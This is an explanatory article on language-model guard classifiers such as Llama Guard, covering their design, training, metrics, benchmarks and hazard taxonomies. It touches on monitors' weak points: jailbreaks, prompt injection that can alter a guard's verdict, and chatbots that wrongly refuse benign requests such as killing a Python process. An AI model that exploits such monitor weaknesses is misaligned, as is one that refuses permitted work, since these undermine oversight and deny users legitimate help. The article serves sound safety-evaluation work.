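# Decoder language models as safety classifiers: zero-shot moderation of prompts and responses

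## How chat moderation is set up and measured

A guard model is a classifier that labels the prompts and responses of another AI system as safe or unsafe. Companies run one alongside a chatbot because the chatbot's training to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails, for instance against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past its safeguards. Before December 2023, the ready-made tools were small classifiers with fixed categories. That month Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that takes a list of harms and the conversation as input, and most open guard models since have followed its design. The arguments for this design are that it can cover new harms and that it is accurate, but both claims are easy to misread without knowing how developers set up and score these classifiers.

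### What a guard model classifies

Prompt classification means judging whether the user's message is harmful, and response classification means judging whether the chatbot's reply is. To judge a reply, the classifier also needs the prompt, because a reply such as "half a litre is enough" is harmless after a question about watering a plant but dangerous after one about a fire bomb. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, treated these as distinct tasks because users mostly ask for information and help while chatbots provide it. The two labels often differ. For example, when a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the prompt is unsafe but the response is safe.

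Some guard models also detect refusals, because harm labels alone cannot show whether the chatbot complied. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a running program. The correct answer and a mistaken refusal on grounds of violence are both harmless, so a developer who wants to find chatbots that refuse too much needs a separate refusal label.

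According to OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, developers can use a verdict to filter content, send a request to review, or intervene with the accounts that submit flagged material. The moderation service can return separate results for the input and the output, but the chat model generates its reply regardless, so the developer's code has to act on the results before the user sees the text. If the application streams the reply, the scores arrive only once the reply is complete, when the user may already have read most of it. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag because it discusses the harm, and advises developers to treat scores as signals rather than automatic blocks.

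### Tokens, encoders and decoders

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an encoder, every token attends to every other, so the numbers that represent a word depend on the words before and after it. The encoder outputs a representation of the whole text, which a small final layer, called the head, turns into scores. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes the encoder as reaching its decision in a single pass over the input.

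Chat models are decoders, meaning that each token attends only to earlier ones and the model predicts what comes next. A decoder computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula converts these logits into probabilities. Developers can turn a decoder into a classifier by having it predict a single word and comparing the logits of "safe" and "unsafe". If the logit of "unsafe" is higher by 2, and only those two words count, the probability of "unsafe" is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 88%. This method takes little compute, whereas a decoder that first writes out its reasoning is much slower because it has to run once for every token it writes.

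A decoder first learns to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples that pair an instruction with the desired reply, so that it can carry out requests, including requests to classify a message under rules given in the instruction.

### The earlier moderation APIs

Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe the model that Jigsaw launched for ten languages in December 2021. It is an encoder with 268 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a smaller version has 102 million. The model's head outputs a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and can also score a fixed number of subtypes. The team fine-tuned the model on 38 million human-labelled records and kept it small for speed. In load tests, the smaller version handled 1,000 queries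 a second on one of Google's AI chips, with a median delay of 45 milliseconds. Jigsaw plans to end the service after 31 December 2026, citing falling demand for a standalone tool (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*).

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned a small GPT decoder into a content classifier. They replaced its final layer, which predicts the next token, with eight heads. Five heads cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and the other three cover sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence. The resulting model returns only eight scores and cannot write text.

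Neither Perspective nor OpenAI's model takes the name or definition of a category as input. One of the OpenAI model's eight outputs means "self-harm" only because training raised its score on texts that annotators had labelled as self-harm. An operator who wants to catch something new, such as advice on evading sanctions, can't do so by describing it to the model. This limit comes from having fixed outputs rather than from using an encoder, since OpenAI's model was a decoder and had it too.

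A new category therefore meant a new round of labelling and training. In the process Markov and colleagues describe, someone has to define the category, write labelling instructions and hold regular sessions with annotators to settle borderline cases. Someone also has to find examples, which can be rare. Among the user prompts that OpenAI sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% hateful threats. At the latter rate, collecting 100 examples by random sampling means going through nearly 600,000 prompts. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current model scores a large pool of traffic and people label the messages with high scores or the most uncertain ones. About 40% of the messages chosen this way fell into at least one harm category, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. Active learning needs a model that already scores the category, so the team started rare categories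 with artificial examples generated by GPT-3.

Public and synthetic examples were a poor substitute for labelled samples of OpenAI's own traffic. A model trained on about 90,000 public examples reached an AUPRC of only 0.063 for self-harm in that traffic (AUPRC runs from 0 to 1 and is explained in the section on metrics below). Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and adding a further 60,000 labelled samples from the traffic raised it to 0.621.

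OpenAI still works this way. It added two categories for advice on wrongdoing, "illicit" and "illicit/violent", in September 2024, when it released a new model based on GPT-4o, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). The moderation API still used that model in June 2026, with 13 fixed categories, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). At release, the model's AUPRC ranged from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content.

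Inan and colleagues objected to using such services as chatbot guards because the services did not distinguish risks posed by the user from those posed by the chatbot, enforced a fixed policy, did not let outsiders fine-tune them, and used small models.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Papers on moderation use "zero-shot" for two tests. A classifier is zero-shot on a dataset if its training data included none of that dataset's examples. It is zero-shot on a category if it has to apply a category or policy that was not in its training data, using only the description.

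Lees and colleagues use "zero-shot" only to mean testing a model on a dataset it was not trained on. They tested their toxicity model this way on TweetEval, a set of tweets labeled for hate against women and immigrants, and it did about as well as an encoder that other researchers had trained on TweetEval. This is good evidence that the toxicity score carries over to a new kind of text, but not that the model can handle new categories, because the researchers had no way to give it TweetEval's definition of hate. For other new kinds of toxicity, such as hate written with emoji, they trained the model further before testing it.

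Inan and colleagues define zero-shot prompting as putting the target category names, with or without descriptions, into the model's input when it runs. This allows tests on categories the model was not trained on, but a zero-shot test may not include any. Violence, hate and sexual content appear in nearly every taxonomy (a list of harm categories, usually with short definitions), so a guard model can be tested on a new dataset with a new taxonomy that still covers only harms it was trained on. A test can show that descriptions extend coverage only if it includes a category missing from the training data.

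Some published scores are not zero-shot in either sense. *GuardReasoner* (2025) introduced a guard model that writes out its reasoning. The model's training data includes the training splits of ToxicChat, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, Aegis and WildGuard, and its benchmarks include the test splits of all five. Such scores fairly measure how well a model learns from labels, but they cannot be compared directly with those of a model that was not trained on those datasets.

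### Metrics, on 1,000 messages

A test set might contain 1,000 messages, 50 of them harmful. If a classifier flags 59 messages, 40 harmful and 19 safe, it misses 10 harmful messages and lets 931 safe ones through.

- Recall, the share of harmful messages that it catches, is 40/50, or 80%.
- Precision, the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, is 40/59, or 68%.
- The false-positive rate, the share of safe messages that it wrongly flags, is 19/950, or 2%.
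- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.68 × 0.80 / (0.68 + 0.80), or about 0.73.

Accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier gets right, is 97% here, but a classifier that never flags anything would score 95%. For this reason, Markov and colleagues used F1 instead of accuracy, even when checking their human annotators.

The 0.73 is F1 on the harmful class, which most guard-model papers report. Macro F1 is the average of F1 on the harmful class and F1 on the safe class. Safe messages are plentiful and easy to classify, so F1 on them is 0.98 and macro F1 is 0.86. Both scores describe the same classifier, so a reader who compares one paper's macro F1 with another's harmful-class F1 can see an improvement that does not exist.

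All of these figures depend on a threshold. Most classifiers output a score, and the operator decides how high it must be for a message to be flagged. With a stricter threshold, the same classifier might flag 30 messages, 28 of them harmful, for a precision of 93% and a recall of 56%. With a looser one, it might flag 150, 48 of them harmful, for a precision of 32% and a recall of 96%. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. It is 1 if every harmful message scores higher than every harmless one. Random scores give an AUPRC of roughly the share of messages that are harmful, 0.05 in this example, so 0.6 is a strong result when harmful messages are rare and a weak one when they make up half the set.

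AUPRC averages over many thresholds that no operator would choose. Na argues that production services fix a small false-positive rate and care about recall at that rate. At a rate of 1%, the classifier in the example can wrongly flag at most nine of the 950 safe messages.

Precision also depends on how common harmful messages are. If a share p of messages is harmful, recall is r and the false-positive rate is f, then precision equals rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). The table keeps recall at 80% and the false-positive rate at 2%, and varies only the share of harmful messages among 100,000.

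| Share harmful | Harmful messages caught | Safe messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 1,900 | 68% |
| 3.4% (any harm, in OpenAI's random samples) | 2,720 | 1,932 | 58% |
| 0.04% (self-harm, in OpenAI's sampled prompts) | 32 | 1,999 | 1.6% |

In the last row, a reviewer would read about 62 false alarms for every real case. Public test sets contain a far higher share of harmful messages than live traffic, so high precision or F1 on them is a poor guide to how many false alarms an operator will see. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over to live traffic better, as long as the messages are similar.

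### The recurring test sets

The same nine datasets recur across papers. The sizes below are for the test sets and come mainly from *ExpGuard* (2026), *GuardReasoner*, *AEGIS* (2024) and Rao and colleagues. Some papers give the size of the whole dataset instead. For example, *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) lists 10,000 items for ToxicChat and about 11,000 for Aegis.

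| Test set | Contents | What the labels cover |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2,853 real user messages to the chatbot Vicuna, including jailbreaks | Prompts |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 texts with labels in OpenAI's eight categories | Prompts |
| Aegis | 359 items under Nvidia's own safety taxonomy | Prompts |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 harmful requests in five areas | Prompts |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests from a benchmark for attacks on chatbots, and replies to them | Prompts and responses, as separate sets |
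| WildGuardTest | 1,725 prompt-response pairs, both plain and adversarial | Prompts, responses and refusals |
| BeaverTails | Questions with chatbot answers | Responses |
| SafeRLHF | Prompts with two responses each and a human choice of the safer one | Responses |
| XSTest | 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe prompts | Prompts; also responses and refusals in a version by Rao and colleagues |

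The OpenAI set is an odd fit for chat because Markov and colleagues drew its items from web pages and model-generated text, although later papers call them prompts. SimpleSafetyTests contains no safe prompts, so a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect F1 on it.

Each test set also reflects its makers' idea of harm. When Rao and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation API, its F1 was 79.0 out of 100 on OpenAI's own set, 25.4 on ToxicChat and 9.6 on the HarmBench prompts. OpenAI had not yet added its categories for advice on wrongdoing, and much of HarmBench consists of requests for such advice, so the 9.6 is probably due more to the missing categories than to poor recognition of the existing ones.

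An average score also depends on which datasets are included and how they are weighted. Rao and colleagues report an average prompt F1 of 86.1 for their WildGuard model, weighting five public datasets equally. *GuardReasoner* reports 78.0 for the same model because it adds WildGuardTest and weights each dataset by its size. With this weighting, ToxicChat, where WildGuard scores 70.8, counts 28 times as much as SimpleSafetyTests, where it scores 99.5.

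The labels are uncertain. Three people annotated every WildGuardTest pair, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for response harm and 0.72 for refusal. For *GuardReasoner*, three annotators relabelled a sample of cases in which the model disagreed with the official label. With the corrected labels, the average prompt F1 of its largest model rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while that of Llama Guard 3 rose from 68.5 to 69.4. The procedure favours GuardReasoner, since the annotators reviewed only its supposed mistakes and could see its explanations. Still, if even part of the correction is right, gaps of one or two F1 points between guard models are smaller than the error in the labels.

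## Llama Guard: a language model that reads a list of harms

Inan and colleagues at Meta published Llama Guard on 7 December 2023. It is a decoder with 7 billion parameters that outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe messages, the categories they violate. The team based the design on their four objections to the earlier moderation APIs.

### Why Meta chose a language model

Llama Guard receives an instruction that names the speaker to judge, so it can separate the user's risks from the chatbot's. The policy is also part of the model's input, so an operator can edit it, whereas earlier moderation tools had fixed policies. Meta released the weights so that developers could fine-tune the model, which they couldn't do with moderation APIs available only as remote services. Inan and colleagues also expected a large language model to be more capable than the smaller models used in earlier tools.

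Only part of this is an argument for a decoder. Open weights solve the access problem for any architecture. An encoder can also learn to treat users and chatbots differently, and later encoders read category names from their input. In 2023, decoders mostly offered convenience. Instruction tuning had already taught them to follow written instructions, so Meta could switch from judging prompts to judging responses, or from one policy to another, by changing a few lines of text.

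Inan and colleagues show that a general-purpose decoder can moderate from a description, but not that a decoder is necessary, because they did not train an encoder on the same data. Prompted without fine-tuning, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.82 on their test prompts and 0.80 on their test responses, compared with 0.87 and 0.88 for Llama Guard. GPT-4 caught more of the harmful prompts (95% against 86%), but 28% of its flags were wrong, compared with 12% of Llama Guard's. Fine-tuning therefore gave higher precision than prompting GPT-4, in a model small enough for developers to run themselves.

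A classifier that can write text also brings new risks, which Inan and colleagues acknowledge. A message might contain instructions that change the verdict, an attack known as prompt injection. Llama Guard might also produce harmful text if someone used it as a chatbot, because Meta had not trained it to be safe in that role.

### The four parts of the input

Llama Guard's input is a single block of text with four parts: the guidelines, the type of classification, the conversation and the output format. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the exact wording.

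The guidelines are a numbered list of categories. Meta's default list has six: Violence and Hate, Sexual Content, Criminal Planning, Guns and Illegal Weapons, Regulated or Controlled Substances, and Self-Harm. Each category has rules headed "Should not" and "Can". Under Criminal Planning, a chatbot should not help people plan theft, kidnapping or financial crimes, but it can explain how criminals commit crimes if the explanation is not detailed enough to serve as a roadmap. Self-Harm also has rules headed "Should", under which the chatbot must point people who want to hurt themselves to health resources. A warm and supportive reply that leaves these out counts as unsafe. Most of the rules describe how a chatbot should behave, although Llama Guard applies the same list to users.

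One word in the instructions, "User" or "Agent", determines whether Llama Guard classifies user prompts or model responses. The word appears in the opening line, which contains the instruction to check that role's messages for unsafe content, and again in a line after the conversation. The conversation can have one turn or several. The model must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line of its output and, if the verdict is "unsafe", the codes of the violated categories on the second.

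In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot tells them to go to the zoo and steal one. To classify the prompt, the operator writes "User" in both places in the instruction and includes only the question, as Meta tells developers to do. The question breaks none of the rules, so the correct output is "safe". To classify the response, the operator changes "User" to "Agent" and adds the chatbot's answer. The correct output is now "unsafe", followed by O3, the code for Criminal Planning.

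The instruction only partly separates the tasks. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from WildGuardTest, replaced every reply with a single space, and asked Llama Guard to judge the reply. A blank reply cannot be harmful, so the probability of "safe" should have been close to 100% in both groups. It averaged 62% after safe prompts and 29% after unsafe ones. The experiment shows that the user's request strongly affects a verdict that should be about the reply, but not how often this changes verdicts on real conversations, where blank replies are rare.

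### Reading a score from the first token

Both "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, so the first output token gives the whole verdict, and its probability can serve as the score.

Suppose that, at the end of the tiger conversation, the logit of "unsafe" is 5.5 and that of "safe" is 4.0. The formula that Liu and colleagues use counts only these two tokens, so the score is e^5.5 / (e^5.5 + e^4.0) = 244.7 / 299.3, or 0.82. A developer can also apply softmax to the entire vocabulary. If all the other tokens add 3 to the denominator, the score becomes 0.81. The two methods give similar scores as long as the model puts nearly all of its probability on "safe" and "unsafe".

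Llama Guard generates the category codes after the verdict and can give them a much lower probability. A code example in the forum thread *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard* shows output in the format of Llama Guard 2, the next version. A user feels low, and the chatbot suggests going to a bar and getting wasted. The model gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.97, but gave the digit that identified the category only 0.73.

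A score of 0.97 can differ widely from the chance that the verdict is right. Liu and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. For Llama Guard's prompt verdicts, the error averaged 28.5 percentage points over seven datasets, with 9 points on OpenAI's set and 68 on the HarmBench prompts. Most of the model's scores on WildGuardTest lay between 90% and 100%. One remedy is to divide both logits by a constant before applying softmax. A constant of 2 would lower the 0.82 in the tiger example to 0.68. This cannot change which of the two words has the higher score, and in Liu and colleagues' tests it reduced the average error only to 26.3 points.

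The same method can produce a separate score for each category. To test for weapons alone, the operator puts only Guns and Illegal Weapons on the list and reads the first token again. The tiger reply should then come out as "safe", because stealing an animal doesn't involve weapons. Inan and colleagues call this a one-against-all test, since messages in every other category count as negatives along with the harmless ones. Scoring a message on all six of Meta's categories takes six runs of the model, while a classifier with fixed heads produces all of its scores in one run.

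### Training the model to follow its list

Meta built Llama Guard on the smallest of its three Llama 2 models to keep running costs low. The team took its prompts from Anthropic's data on chatbot harmlessness, keeping only the first user message of each conversation. One of Meta's internal Llama models then wrote new replies, some cooperative and some refusals. According to Meta's model card, the team used jailbreaking techniques to obtain harmful replies. Meta's red team, which normally attacks models to find weaknesses, labelled each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe and assigned it a category.

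The resulting dataset has 13,997 pairs of prompts and replies, far fewer than Perspective's 38 million records. It contains 6,769 unsafe prompts and 7,447 unsafe replies, so at least 678 pairs have a safe prompt and an unsafe reply. A random 3:1 split left about 10,500 pairs for training and 3,500 for testing. Training took 500 steps, or about one pass over the data, on a single machine with eight GPUs.

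If Meta had put all six categories into every training input, the list would have carried no information. The model could have memorized the six kinds of harm and produced the right labels without using the list. An operator could then have deleted a category without changing the verdicts.

To prevent this, the team altered some of the training examples. In one procedure, they deleted every category that the message violated and changed the label to "safe". For example, the tiger reply would be labeled "unsafe" with Criminal Planning on the list and "safe" without it. The conversation is identical in both cases, so the model can fit both labels only by using the list. In another procedure, they deleted a random number of categories that the message did not violate and kept the label. Without this second procedure, examples with short lists would nearly always be labeled "safe", and the model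 could learn to predict the label from the length of the list. The team also shuffled the numbering. O3 might mean Criminal Planning in one example and Sexual Content in the next, so the model has to find the right code in the list each time.

Deleting and shuffling categories only changes which of the six appear and in what order. No training example adds a seventh category or makes the definition of an existing one stricter or looser. The model could therefore fit all of the labels by recognising the category names, without using the rules under them. This training prepares the model well for an operator who wants to switch off a known category, but to handle a new category it has to rely on what Llama 2 had already learned. Inan and colleagues do not report results for a model trained without the deletions and shuffling, so the effect of these procedures is unknown.

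### Results against the APIs

The paper's main results are AUPRC scores. For the APIs, the team used the highest score that any category received. For Llama Guard, they put the categories of each test set into the input.

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
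| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard had an advantage on Meta's own sets because the prompts, annotators and categories were the same as in its training data. The rival APIs also lacked some of the categories. OpenAI's API had none for criminal planning, weapons or drugs, which together make up 69% of the harmful prompts in Meta's data.

Scores for single categories show this. The team could not restrict the APIs to one of Meta's categories, so it gave them an easier test, with only harmless messages as negatives. The last column below is the approximate AUPRC of random scores on that test, calculated from the number of prompts in each category.

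| Category | Prompts in Meta's data | Llama Guard | OpenAI API | Random scores, API test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and Hate | 1,750 | 0.857 | 0.666 | 0.19 |
| Sexual Content | 283 | 0.692 | 0.231 | 0.04 |
| Criminal Planning | 3,915 | 0.927 | 0.596 | 0.35 |
| Guns and Illegal Weapons | 166 | 0.798 | 0.035 | 0.02 |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | 566 | 0.944 | 0.085 | 0.07 |
| Self-Harm | 89 | 0.842 | 0.417 | 0.01 |

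OpenAI's API was barely better than chance on weapons and drugs, as expected of a classifier without those categories. Llama Guard was also well ahead on violence, sexual content and self-harm, which both tools cover, although the labels for these followed Meta's definitions. The self-harm figure is imprecise because only about two dozen of the 89 self-harm prompts were in the test set, so a single changed verdict moves recall by about four points.

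The paper's per-category results for GPT-4 also need careful reading, because the team probably reused a single verdict for all six categories instead of asking about each. The published figures imply about 620 to 640 false alarms in every category, the same as for GPT-4's overall verdicts. The low precision in some categories, such as 5% for weapons and 4% for self-harm, therefore probably doesn't show that GPT-4 was unable to judge one category at a time.

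OpenAI's API beat Llama Guard by 0.009 on OpenAI's own test set, which favored the API. ToxicChat is the fairest of the four tests because none of the three tools had trained on it, and Llama Guard led by 0.038 on that test. All three tools scored lower on ToxicChat, partly because harm is rarer there. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) found 7.1% of the messages toxic, whereas 48% of the prompts in Meta's data are unsafe.

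Small models trained on labelled examples from ToxicChat did better. Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small encoder, on half of the dataset and reached an F1 of 0.72 on the other half. LMSYS's *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card* reports an AUPRC of 0.885 for T5-large, an encoder-decoder model with about a ninth of Llama Guard's parameters. That result is for a January 2024 version of the test set, on which OpenAI's updated API scored 0.631. These comparisons mainly show how much labels from the target traffic help, since Llama Guard had none.

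*Toxicity Detection for Free* reports that Llama Guard caught only 5.25% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat when the threshold was strict enough to keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, as a busy service might require. At the same rate, a detector that needs much less computation caught 42.54%. This detector uses the logits that a chat model computes for the first token of its reply, because words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", get higher logits when the prompt is toxic. A simple regression turns those logits into a score.

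Newer models have since outperformed the original Llama Guard. *ExpGuard* re-tested it in 2026 on six public prompt sets, where its F1 averaged 69.7 out of 100, compared with 78.9 for Llama Guard 3, 84.2 for WildGuard and 85.7 for the new ExpGuard model. On responses, the original averaged 57.7 and WildGuard 78.8. The 2023 model still beat all four older moderation tools in the comparison. The best of these, Azure's, averaged 48.1 on prompts.

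### How far the model adapts to a new list

Inan and colleagues concluded that Llama Guard has "a high degree of adaptability", based mainly on a test on OpenAI's dataset. With Meta's categories in the input, the model's AUPRC was 0.837. When the team replaced them with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions, the AUPRC rose to 0.847. When they also added two to four examples for each category, including harmless ones that resembled violations, it reached 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's API.

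The new categories alone thus raised the score by one point, too little to show that the model used them. *AEGIS* reports that Nvidia re-ran Llama Guard on the same dataset with Meta's default categories and got 0.845. The two runs with the default list differed by 0.008, almost as much as the gain from swapping lists. On ToxicChat, Nvidia's run with the default list scored 0.664, above the 0.626 that Meta reported with an adapted one. Differences in implementation may explain this, but the results on neither dataset suggest that a list adapted to the dataset helped much.

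One reason may be that the new list could do little to raise the score. Most of the harms in OpenAI's set were already on Meta's list, so although the test was zero-shot on the dataset, few of the categories were new. A model that ignored the new list would still flag most of the right messages, and the score does not depend on which category the model names.

The per-category results on OpenAI's set come closer to such a test, and they were lower. OpenAI's labels separate hate, hateful threats and violence, but Meta's training data does not, and it has no specific guidance on harassment, graphic violence or sexual content involving minors. In a one-against-all test, the model also loses points when it flags a harmful message under the wrong category. Part of the drop comes from the metric, because a single category has fewer positives than all categories combined. Adding examples narrowed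 the gaps here too, which suggests that a few examples convey a new boundary better than a short description does, though they make the input longer on every run.

The evidence from further fine-tuning is stronger. Inan and colleagues trained both Llama Guard and the original Llama 2 on different amounts of ToxicChat's training data. Llama Guard needed 20% of the data to match Llama 2 trained on all of it. If they used the full training half of the dataset, 20% is about 1,000 messages, of which around 70 would be toxic. This may be the paper's most useful result for a company with its own policy and a small labelling budget. It shows that training to moderate under one taxonomy carries over to another, but the list of harms in the input may not be the reason, since a classifier with fixed outputs might also learn a second policy faster after learning a first.

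Before fine-tuning on ToxicChat, Llama 2 produced only malformed output when the team asked it for a verdict, so they recorded its AUPRC as zero, compared with 0.626 for Llama Guard. Meta's training clearly taught Llama Guard to answer in the required form, but the zero exaggerates the difference between the two models. A decoder assigns logits to "safe" and "unsafe" whatever it goes on to write, so the team could have scored Llama 2 from its first token too. It might have done badly, but even random scores get an AUPRC above zero.

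Nvidia's tests also show that a model can rank messages well under a new policy and still classify them poorly. On Nvidia's test set, Llama Guard with its default list had an AUPRC of 0.930 but an F1 of only 0.62. Nvidia then fine-tuned it on 11,000 examples labelled under Nvidia's taxonomy. AUPRC rose by only 0.011, while F1 rose to 0.85 in the stricter of two versions, which treats ambiguous messages as unsafe. The original model already ranked most harmful messages above most harmless ones, so much of the improvement probably came from a change in the threshold between "safe" and "unsafe". An operator with a few hundred labelled messages might get much of the same improvement by choosing a better threshold.

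Llama Guard did worse on specialised harms. *ExpGuard* includes a test set of finance, medical and legal content, with prompts such as a request for ways to obscure "haircuts", the discounts that lenders apply to the value of risky assets. Llama Guard's F1 on the prompts was 66.3 in finance, 65.9 in law and 41.2 in medicine. Meta's default list includes financial crimes but no medical harms apart from drugs and self-harm, which may explain part of the gap. OpenAI's API, an older tool with a smaller model, scored 0.5 on the whole set, so Llama Guard covered far more of these harms.

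*DynaGuard* (2025) describes Llama Guard's zero-shot generalisation as limited outside areas related to toxicity. In one example, from the forum post *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, celmore25 had written a category that forbade discussing competitors of the bank JP Morgan. In the test conversation, the user asked about savings rates and then whether they could do the same with Goldman Sachs, but the model kept returning "safe".

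A member of Meta's Llama team replied that generalisation could still be limited for categories far from ordinary content moderation, and pointed to a similar complaint about the first Llama Guard. The Meta employee rewrote the rule to forbid any mention of competing banks and to list Goldman Sachs among them, which raised the probability of the "unsafe" token from 0.020 to 0.148. Adding a note to the conversation that Goldman Sachs is a competitor, and that the conversation therefore engages with one, raised it to 0.202. An operator could still catch this message by setting a low threshold for the category, but would need labelled examples to choose the threshold. The employee also suggested fine-tuning the model on the new policy, which again requires collecting or generating training data for each new category.

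## Llama Guard 3 and 4: coverage of a standard list of hazards

Llama Guard adapts poorly to categories it wasn't trained on, so its coverage depends heavily on which harms Meta includes in training. In April 2024, Meta began to replace its own six categories with a list from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers. The new list covers five harms that the original categories left out, including defamation and breaches of privacy.

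### The MLCommons list

MLCommons wrote its list to test chatbots, not to train guard models. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe 13 hazards. They gave priority to replies that involve widely recognised crimes or pose heightened risks to society or individuals. The working group that drew up the list, which included several Meta employees, reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewed 12 experts from civil society.

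For most crimes on the list, a reply is unsafe if it enables, encourages or endorses the act, and safe if it only describes the act or gives facts about it. Vidgen and colleagues define "enable" as giving information that materially exceeds common knowledge. A chatbot can explain what money laundering is, but should not plan how to launder a particular sum.

Meta built Llama Guard 2 to support the new list, although *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B* (2024) mentions only 11 training categories. In July 2024, Meta released Llama Guard 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on all 13 hazards and on a fourteenth category for chatbots that can run code. The table summarises the definitions in Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* and gives the closest of the original six categories, mostly following a comparison by Vidgen and colleagues.

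| Category | What makes a reply unsafe | Closest of Meta's first six |
|---|---|---|
| S1 Violent Crimes | Supports terrorism, murder, assault or animal abuse | Violence and Hate; Criminal Planning |
| S2 Non-Violent Crimes | Supports fraud, theft, threats, drug or weapons crimes, or hacking | Criminal Planning; Guns and Illegal Weapons; Regulated or Controlled Substances |
| S3 Sex-Related Crimes | Supports trafficking, sexual assault, harassment or prostitution | Criminal Planning |
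| S4 Child Sexual Exploitation | Contains, describes or supports sexual abuse of children | Criminal Planning |
| S5 Defamation | Is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation | None |
| S6 Specialized Advice | Gives specialised financial, medical or legal advice, or calls dangerous things safe | None |
| S7 Privacy | Contains sensitive, nonpublic personal information | None |
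| S8 Intellectual Property | May violate someone's intellectual property rights | None |
| S9 Indiscriminate Weapons | Supports making chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons | Violence and Hate; Criminal Planning |
| S10 Hate | Demeans people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability | Violence and Hate |
| S11 Suicide & Self-Harm | Supports suicide, self-injury or disordered eating | Self-Harm |
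| S12 Sexual Content | Contains erotica | Sexual Content |
| S13 Elections | Gives false information about electoral systems or how to vote | None |
| S14 Code Interpreter Abuse | Attacks the system that runs the chatbot's code | None |

Meta hoped that a common list of hazards would make guard models easier to compare, since each tends to do best on tests that follow its own policy. This has only partly happened. *SalamahBench* (2026) notes that several laboratories use the MLCommons list as a reference, but many organisations keep their own definitions.

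The standard has also changed. *AILuminate* (2025) presents version 1.0 of the benchmark, which has 12 hazards because it moves elections into specialised advice. This version allows such advice if the reply includes a disclaimer, and annotators are instructed not to judge accuracy. A medical answer is therefore acceptable with a disclaimer and unacceptable without one, whether or not it is correct. Meta's definition makes no exception for disclaimers, so the answer would violate it in either case.

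### The 1B and 12B versions

In September 2024, Meta released a smaller model that is cheaper to deploy. It drops the code interpreter category and keeps the other 13. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B* reports that the smaller model has an F1 of 0.899 on an internal English test, compared with 0.939 for the 8B model, and a false-positive rate of 9.0%, compared with 4.0%. The F1 gap is much wider in Hindi, where the smaller model scores 0.680 and the 8B model scores 0.871.

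Meta also made a compressed version for phones by removing layers, training the remaining network to match the 8B model's logits, and storing the weights at lower precision. It cut the output layer from about 128,000 tokens to the 20 needed for "safe", "unsafe" and the category codes. This smaller layer resembles a classifier's fixed head, except that the categories still come from the input. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) reports a size of 440 MB and a first token within 2.5 seconds on an ordinary Android phone. The compressed model's English F1 matches that of the uncompressed 1B model, but on XSTest, where many safe prompts resemble dangerous ones, the false-positive rate rises from 6.8% to 15.2%.

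Llama Guard 4 keeps the 14 categories and adds support for images. Meta released it on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025). Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, whose layers contain one subnetwork that processes every token and 16 others that each process only some. Meta removed those 16, which left a decoder with 12 billion parameters. It then fine-tuned the decoder on data from Llama Guard 3 8B and from an earlier image model, Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*. The main gain is on prompts with several images, where NVIDIA lists an F1 of 52%, up 17 points. The earlier image model could process only the last image in that test. F1 did not change in languages other than English.

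### One message under three lists

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a message telling an ex-partner to pay £500 or see their nude photos posted online.

Until September 2024, OpenAI's moderation API had eleven categories. None covered blackmail, so harassment was the closest fit. The blackmail request belongs under Criminal Planning, one of Llama Guard's original six categories.

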